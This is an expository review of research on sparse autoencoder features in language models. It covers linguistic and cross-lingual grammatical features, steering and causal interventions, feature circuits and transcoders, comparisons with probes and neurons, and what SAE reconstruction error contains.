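Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, studied far more linguistic phenomena in less depth. They took 99 English and 46 Chinese phenomena from textbooks, ranging from past tense to metaphor and politeness. For each, they made 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally different sentences that do not. They then looked for matching features in SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

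Jing and colleagues scored each feature by two probabilities. Sufficiency is how often adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, among sentence pairs where it was off without the phenomenon. Necessity is how often removing the phenomenon turns the feature off, among pairs where it was on with the phenomenon. For example, if a feature is on only with the phenomenon in 30 pairs, on in both sentences in 10, and off in both in 10, its sufficiency and necessity are both 30/40, or 0.75. They ranked features by the harmonic mean of the two, which is also 0.75 in this example. In the four layers they report, the selected features averaged 0.82 for English syntax, 0.75 for English morphology (the forms of words) and 0.64 for Chinese morphology.

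These averages probably overstate how well the features match the categories. The researchers picked the best of more than 75,000 features per layer, with GPT-4o checking the top ten, and scored them on the same sentences they had used to pick them. The sentence pairs also allow other explanations. A feature for ungrammatical phrases would separate "I like these books" from "I like these book" as well as a plural feature would. Similarly, a feature for the word "like" would be mistaken for a simile feature if tested on "Her eyes shine like stars" and "Her eyes shine".

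Jing and colleagues then edited features for five phenomena. They set a feature to 10 to strengthen it or to 0 to remove it, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the output. The table gives the percentage of successes for these edits and for control edits to random features from the same layer.

| Phenomenon | Strengthened | Random control | Removed | Random control |
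|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Strengthening a feature had a larger effect than the control in every row, but removing one clearly did so only for politeness. For past tense, the difference was two outputs in 50 trials, and removing a random feature reduced similes slightly more often than removing the simile feature. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features contribute to the same phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing. But when they edited up to four features together for similes and politeness, the advantage over random edits hardly grew.

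One way to test whether a feature tracks meaning is to paraphrase or translate the text and see whether the feature still activates. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did so in several languages. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu report features for particular cultures that stay the same under paraphrase and across task formats. In an example from LinguaLens, a pronoun referring to an apple activated the "apple" feature at layer 15 but not at layer 6. A feature that responds to a pronoun according to its referent can't be tracking spelling, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

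### Categories shared between languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues give the best evidence that a grammatical category can span languages. They used sentences in 23 languages, with words labeled for number, gender, tense and similar properties. For each property in each language, they trained a probe on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built to be multilingual. They then found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe.

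For some properties, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50% (shared features divided by all features on either list). At 50%, two lists of 32 share about 21 features, whereas random lists would almost never share any. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing the features shared by at least two languages cut the accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%.

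Nothing in the procedure forced the probes for different languages to rely on the same features, so this is evidence of sharing, though it may overstate the amount. The SAEs were trained mostly on English text, and an SAE tends to lack features for things that are rare in its training text. They might therefore have no feature for a unit that the model uses only for Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the SAEs also reconstructed other languages well, but good reconstruction does not rule this out.

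A gender feature common to French and German can't be following a property of the objects that nouns name, since the word for "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German. In both languages, though, a noun's gender affects the form of the words around it. Brinkmann and colleagues stress that grammatical categories do not match one to one across languages. Categories are not always separate within a language either. Singular and masculine, which the French pronoun "il" expresses together, shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of categories.

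The researchers also tested whether the features affect what the model writes, not just the probes. They had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed a single feature for tense, gender or number. This was often enough to change the property in the translation, and other properties rarely changed with it. For some properties, one feature was not enough, and the edits needed values beyond the normal range, which the researchers tuned for each property and language. Some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output.

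*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) studied tense in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers shortlisted SAE features that helped a classifier tell the tenses apart and whose directions resembled those of English words such as "did" and "will". The second criterion favours features for those words, whether or not the features represent tense in general. The researchers then multiplied the features' values while the model chose one of three options to fill a gap, as in "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman".

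At the best settings, accuracy rose from 39% to 50% for the present tense, from 77% to 85% for the future and from 81% to 84% for the past. Reducing the features to a tenth of their value lowered accuracy by at most three points. Tumurchuluun and colleagues infer that other features in the model can compensate.

They also report that the English features for past and present tense work in German, but their figures support this only weakly. Doubling the present-tense features at layer 16 raised German accuracy from 61% to 71%, but reducing them to a tenth raised it to 72%. If the features simply stood for the present tense, these two edits should have had opposite effects.

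The SAE's feature values for future sentences formed a distinct cluster, while those for past and present sentences were harder to separate. The researchers recorded activations on the main verb, which is the same token in "we lack" and "we will lack", so the cluster may reflect the preceding "will" rather than future time. Testing sentences such as "we may lack" would help distinguish these explanations. If a supposed future feature were also active there, it would match the class in which some grammarians put both "will" and "may".

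### Languages and scripts

Features for whole languages seem easier to find. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces a score for how specific a feature is to one language. Removing a language's high-scoring features harmed the model's abilities in that language and left other languages almost unaffected. Some languages had several such features, and removing them together had more effect than removing them separately.

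Such a feature may mark only a script, as in the earlier example of Hindi. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Verma and colleagues (2026) on script-sensitive representations, and say it calls for two controls: the same content in different languages, and the same text in different scripts. Serbian would suit the second control because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

The opposite control keeps the letters the same and changes the language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) takes sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and puts them after a sentence in Spanish, Portuguese or French. The ambiguous words are identical each time, so any difference in a feature's activity on them must come from the context.

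A model also has to choose which language to write in, and *Language Defaults Before Content* found that SAE features explained this choice poorly. Around layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, copying the activation on the last token of a translation prompt for English into a prompt for another language switched 76–97% of outputs to English. An average activation from many English prompts worked as well as the activation from a prompt with the same content, so the switch behaves like a single direction. The researchers also checked by hand which language each SAE feature responded to. Removing features for the original language, adding features for English, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, the same as without any edit.

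At layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features could rebuild only about half of the switching direction (by squared length), though 50 random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would be expected to rebuild just 2%. The researchers acknowledge that a different dictionary might do better.

For closely related languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), the features rebuilt 91–95% of the difference, but editing them did not change the output language either. This is weaker evidence against the features, because even copying the whole activation changed the language in only 6–7% of cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no feature exclusive to one language, but the SAE reconstructed those activations too poorly for a firm conclusion.

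### Languages with a known grammar

Artificial languages avoid the dispute over categories, because researchers write the grammar themselves. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Abhinav Menon and colleagues trained small language models on strings of matching brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simplified English grammar, then trained SAEs on the models' activations. The SAEs often learned features that matched properties of the grammar, but the results depended heavily on the training settings. Some features correlated with a property of the input but did not affect the model's output.

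A feature can describe a string correctly without affecting the model's output. Suppose a language has round and square brackets, and the most recently opened bracket must close first. After both "([" and "(([", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", although the first string has two open brackets and the second has three. A feature that counts open brackets would describe both strings correctly, but changing the count from three to two should not affect the next token. Changing a feature for the type of the innermost open bracket should affect it. In English, a researcher who found a feature that correlated with a grammatical category but had no effect on the output could not easily tell whether the problem was the category or the feature.

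Knowing the grammar that generated a text is not enough to tell which categories the model uses. Different sets of rules can generate the same strings, and a model may learn to predict the strings without learning any of the rules that produced them.

### When a mismatch might be a discovery

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature matching no category linguists have named may mark a real division they have overlooked. This is plausible, especially since linguists disagree about the categories they have named. But if every mismatch is treated as the discovery of a new category, no result could count against the features.

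Some unfamiliar divisions come from how text is split into tokens for the model. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". A feature for "holds" after "up" would correspond to nothing in English grammar, but the model's computation could depend on it. Some of the word-fragment features that often fail to recur between training runs may be of this kind.

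Pythia has separate plural features for people and for objects. Some languages also make this distinction, such as Mandarin, whose plural suffix "-men" attaches mainly to words for people. But Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that should have been one, because several features for grammatical number had almost the same connections to the rest of the model. In Gemma and Llama, a single plural feature had the largest effect in every type of sentence they tested.

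Their measure could not have detected one likely use of the division, which is to predict different verbs. A model might use separate plural features to predict "believe" after nouns for people and "glow" after "lamps". The measure discounts edits that change which verb the model predicts, so that it can isolate the choice between singular and plural forms. If the model does use the features this way, swapping them should change which verbs are likely but leave agreement intact. If the swap changes neither, the simpler explanation is that the SAE has divided one category in two.

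## Whether the model computes with the features

An SAE feature could recur in every training run and match a grammatical category perfectly without the model using it. Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses the feature, and it is often unclear what a successful intervention establishes.

### Predicting, steering and using

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by the evidence each claim needs. Suppose a feature is active on the prompts that a model refuses to answer. This association shows that refusal can be predicted from the activations, but an earlier part of the model might cause both the feature's activity and the refusal. If changing the feature changes how often the model refuses, then the feature can influence refusal under the conditions tested. This still does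 not show that the feature causes the model's ordinary refusals. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe weaker evidence as if it were the stronger kind.

Steering results are especially easy to overinterpret. At its last step, a language model compares the final activation with a direction for each token in its vocabulary. Adding the direction for "Paris" at an earlier layer will usually make "Paris" more likely because some of it persists to the end, even if that layer never produces anything in that direction by itself.

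An SAE feature that detects something in the input often can't make the model produce it in the output, and vice versa. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored each feature on how well it tracks patterns in the input and on how recognisable its effect on the output is, and found that few features scored high on both.

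Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) offer a stricter standard in *Causal Abstraction*. They start from a simple algorithm with named variables and ask when it accurately describes a network. For verb agreement, the algorithm might store the subject's number in a variable N and choose the verb to match. If it runs on "The men in the park" but N is given its value from "The man in the park", it returns "is". The network is then run on the first sentence with a feature's value copied from the second. If the network also gives "is" a higher probability than "are", and the two agree in nearly all such cases, the feature plays the role of N. These swaps, called interchange interventions, use values that the model itself produces, so they avoid the extreme settings in many steering demonstrations, such as the Golden Gate Bridge one.

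### What an edit isolates

The first section gave an edit that preserves the SAE's error. In the letters that Lamsiyah and colleagues use, an activation is h = b + Dz + e, where b is the decoder's bias, D the dictionary, z the list of feature values and e the error, and the edit is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list. Any change in the output then comes from the change in feature values.

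The invented SAE in the first section reconstructed the activation (−1, 2) as (−1.2, 1.6), using one feature. If later layers use only the second number, removing the feature with this edit lowers that number from 2 to 0.4, so the feature accounts for 1.6 of it. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction lowers it to 0, which overstates the feature's effect by the 0.4 that the SAE missed.

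Keeping the error also causes problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the edited activation may be one the model would never produce. If someone removes a feature for Paris, for instance, the error may still contain traces of Paris. They recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. The traces also make a failed edit hard to interpret, because they may give the model enough information about Paris to answer as before.

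### An edit that works through an unused route

Even an interchange intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In the first section's three-number example, an edit took its information from a number that doesn't affect the output and acted through another that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same thing in GPT-2 Small (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023).

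They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how it does this. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Layer 8 also has an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

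Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched the MLP's 3,072 neurons for one direction that would make GPT-2 give the wrong name when they copied its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. The table shows how far each copy reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference would disappear on average.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers reversed |
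|---|---|---|
| the MLP's entire activity | −8% | 0% |
| the direction they found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| only its part that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| only its part that cannot | 0% | 0% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. The MLP passes only 768 numbers on to the rest of the model, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output. The copied direction combined a part that differs between the two sentences but has no effect on the output with a second part that is nearly the same in both but would alter the output if changed. When the two parts have equal weight, copying the direction changes the second part by half of the difference between the sentences along the first.

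The same search in the residual stream after layer 8 worked much better. Copying the direction it found reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the ineffective part of the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they see such directions as a normal part of how networks spread information over many neurons. They also count an edit that reverses 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts half of the preference matters even if it rarely reverses the answer alone.

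The reply's main argument uses a toy network with hidden numbers (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second number plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying the component along this trimmed direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would fail the test. But the trimmed direction is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because with a single output every trimmed direction lies along the same line. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute, but an MLP with 768 outputs can distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one.

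The MLP result might also arise because two directions in the MLP both carry the names' order and normally cancel out, so that editing one stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but they find it implausible because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would have to contain such a pair.

None of these experiments used an SAE. The direction came from a search that rewarded changing the answer, which SAE training does not do. But someone who tries thousands of SAE features and keeps the one with the largest effect is doing a milder search of the same kind. Makelov and colleagues think such results are less likely in the residual stream, so the risk is probably lower for SAEs trained there. A sensible check is to copy the component's entire activation first. If that has no effect, a feature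 within the component is a doubtful cause.

### Circuits built from SAE features

If a model computes with its features, researchers should be able to follow a computation from one feature to the next. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this for verb agreement in Pythia 70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in every layer. They then treated each SAE feature, and each SAE's error, as a node in the model's computation.

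To estimate a node's importance, they compared two sentences that differ in the subject's number. If m is the model's preference for one verb form over another, and a node's value is a in the first sentence and a′ in the second, then the effect of swapping the value is approximately

(∂m/∂a)(a′ − a)

Gradients give this estimate for many nodes at once, and the researchers improved it by averaging the gradient over ten points between a′ and a. They kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains, so 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

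Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb. One circuit handled sentences beginning like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some of its features detected the number of the main subject, others detected the relative clause, and later ones promoted singular or plural verbs. This is much better evidence of a mechanism than a single successful edit, because the features form a plausible sequence of steps for doing the task.

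But the readable version leaves out a great deal. The researchers raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand, and the resulting 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The larger circuits also contained error nodes, each a whole vector with no description. The errors made up 1–15% of the variation in activations, but removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. The measurements began at layer 2 because earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences.

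In another test, Marks and colleagues took a classifier meant to recognise a person's profession but trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the descriptions of the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. This result is mainly about usefulness, but it also shows that people's labels for these features predicted the effect of removing them.

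### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computes one state from another. A transcoder is a related network that approximates one of these steps. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using a small number of active features, so each feature stands for a piece of the computation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into Anthropic's main method for studying circuits. Each feature in their transcoders takes input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow. The team trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features. When they replaced all the smaller model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50%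 of prompts. This test was harder than one on ordinary text because it used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, in which each connection is the activity of one feature multiplied by its weight on another. These steps guarantee the exact match, so it is not evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

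Their addition example shows how informative this can be. For 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This answer is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9, which would be surprising if Haiku had simply memorised the sum. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92. The researchers describe their checks overall as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

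The graphs leave much unexplained. Removing the less important parts of a graph typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers also group features by hand; for example, they group three that respond to "digital" in different contexts. In the companion study of Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves.

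Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025) reduced this last gap by dividing the score that an attention head gives to two tokens into contributions from pairs of features. Other researchers can now make attribution graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for models that already have transcoders. These graphs also include error nodes. Transcoders share a weakness with SAEs, because their training penalises feature activity and can therefore favour combined features.

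### Comparisons that bear on usefulness

Many of the best-known results against SAEs come from comparisons with simpler methods. For example, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features did not outperform the activations themselves across 113 classification tasks. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAE classifiers that combined information from many tokens at first seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when the competing classifiers could do the same.

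This result is about how useful SAE features are. Because feature values contain no more information than the activation, even a perfect list of true features might only tie with a good probe. The tests with few labelled examples are somewhat more relevant to whether the features reflect real structure. If a property had its own SAE feature, a classifier would only need to find that feature, which should take fewer examples than learning a direction from scratch. SAE features gave no advantage in these tests, which suggests that many of the tested properties had no such feature. But people chose those properties, and the model may not represent them as separate units.

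Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025, when it announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. The team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of messages but distinctly worse on new ones. A probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new kinds than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent.

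Prompting steers models better than SAE features do on AxBench, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 500 concepts, but this also has little bearing on whether the features are real. Steering performance also depends on which features are used. When Arad and colleagues excluded features with little recognisable effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

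The gap was also large on CLaS-Bench (Daniil Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well different methods make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The score combines how often the answers are in the right language with how relevant they are, averaged over 32 languages. The researchers subtracted average activations to get a direction for each language, which scored 84.5. The same method with SAE features scored 42.3, lower than the 67.7 for asking in the prompt.

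Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the SAE as the cause. The best setting for plain directions was at layer 20 and the best for SAE directions at layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five layers. Damage from poor reconstruction is not the explanation, because the SAE edits preserved the error. But the error can matter in another way. If a bar denotes an average over texts in language A or B, then

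h̄_A − h̄_B = D(z̄_A − z̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

The left side is the plain direction, and the first term on the right is the SAE's version of it. At the same layer, with every feature included, the two differ only by the last term. If the SAE's errors differ systematically between languages, steering with its features leaves out part of what distinguishes the languages. This may have happened in Gemma 3 4B, where the most relevant features could rebuild only about half of the direction that switches the output language.

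### Comparisons with other candidate units

Other comparisons test more directly whether the model computes with SAE features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the sentences about Mary and John because independent work had already shown that GPT-2 uses the two names and their order there. For each value these can take, such as "the recipient is Mary", they averaged the model's activations on sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This supervised dictionary describes every sentence with three features. Swapping one feature for another usually changed the model's answer in the same way as changing the sentence itself.

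They then tested whether SAEs allowed equally precise edits by removing one feature and adding another, and measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without that measurement, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order would look perfect, because swapping its single active feature would replace the whole activation.

L1 SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs were competitive with it, and so were gated SAEs, which determine whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. They did best when an algorithm could choose whichever features suited each edit. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse. So SAEs can learn features that act on the same variables as the model's own computation, at least under very favourable conditions. The successful SAEs here were trained only on sentences of this kind, and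 the TopK SAEs used three active features, the same number as the supervised dictionary. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than those trained on the task.

The most serious challenge to a special role for SAE features comes from research on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP first computes a wide layer of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, and then mixes them into an output with fewer entries. Earlier comparisons treated these mixed entries as the neurons. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of the wide layer's neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output entries.

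A better method of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features. A circuit of about 200 neurons was then almost perfectly faithful, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of the model's performance on the task. This undoes one of the main arguments for treating SAE features as privileged units, that circuits made of them are far more compact than circuits made of neurons.

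Arora and colleagues also reproduced a circuit that Anthropic had found with transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Of 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

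It doesn't follow that neurons are the true features. A neuron with a clear role in questions about capitals may respond to something unrelated in other texts, like the neuron in an early example that responded to both citations and Korean. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand and admit that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Both descriptions could be correct, since a feature of an MLP's output can be a combination of neurons. But neurons have the clear advantage that together they reproduce the MLP exactly.

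### What the unexplained part contains

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The error is therefore not just random noise, which would limit precision without hiding any structure.

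Features missing from the dictionary would make part of the error predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation is 3d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are feature directions at right angles, and the dictionary contains only d₁. The error is 2d₂, which one can recover by measuring how far the activation extends along d₂. The predictable part of the error may therefore contain features that a larger dictionary would learn.

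The other part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, seems different. It contained fewer features still to be learned, and SAEs trained on it did worse. It also accounted for a proportionate share of the harm to the model's performance when reconstructions replaced activations, so the model's computation depends on it. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. A more careful search for the best code reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, which suggests that the SAE's one-pass encoder is not the main cause. Using information from an earlier layer's SAE reduced it more. Some of this error might come from curved or otherwise complicated units that single directions describe badly, but the experiments do not establish that.

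A small error can also contain much of what matters for a particular task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda tested this on the sentences about Mary and John by replacing each activation with the average activation plus the SAE's error. If the features contained all the relevant information, the model should do no better than with the average alone. This was nearly true for SAEs trained on these sentences but not for SAEs trained on ordinary web text, whose errors therefore contained some of the information about the names. Most published SAEs are also trained on general text.

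Reconstruction error limits what anyone can conclude from a list of features or a circuit. In Anthropic's attribution graphs, error nodes have no incoming connections, so an explanation cannot be traced back past one. A claim that no feature of a certain kind contributed to an answer therefore covers only the part of the computation that does not pass through error nodes.
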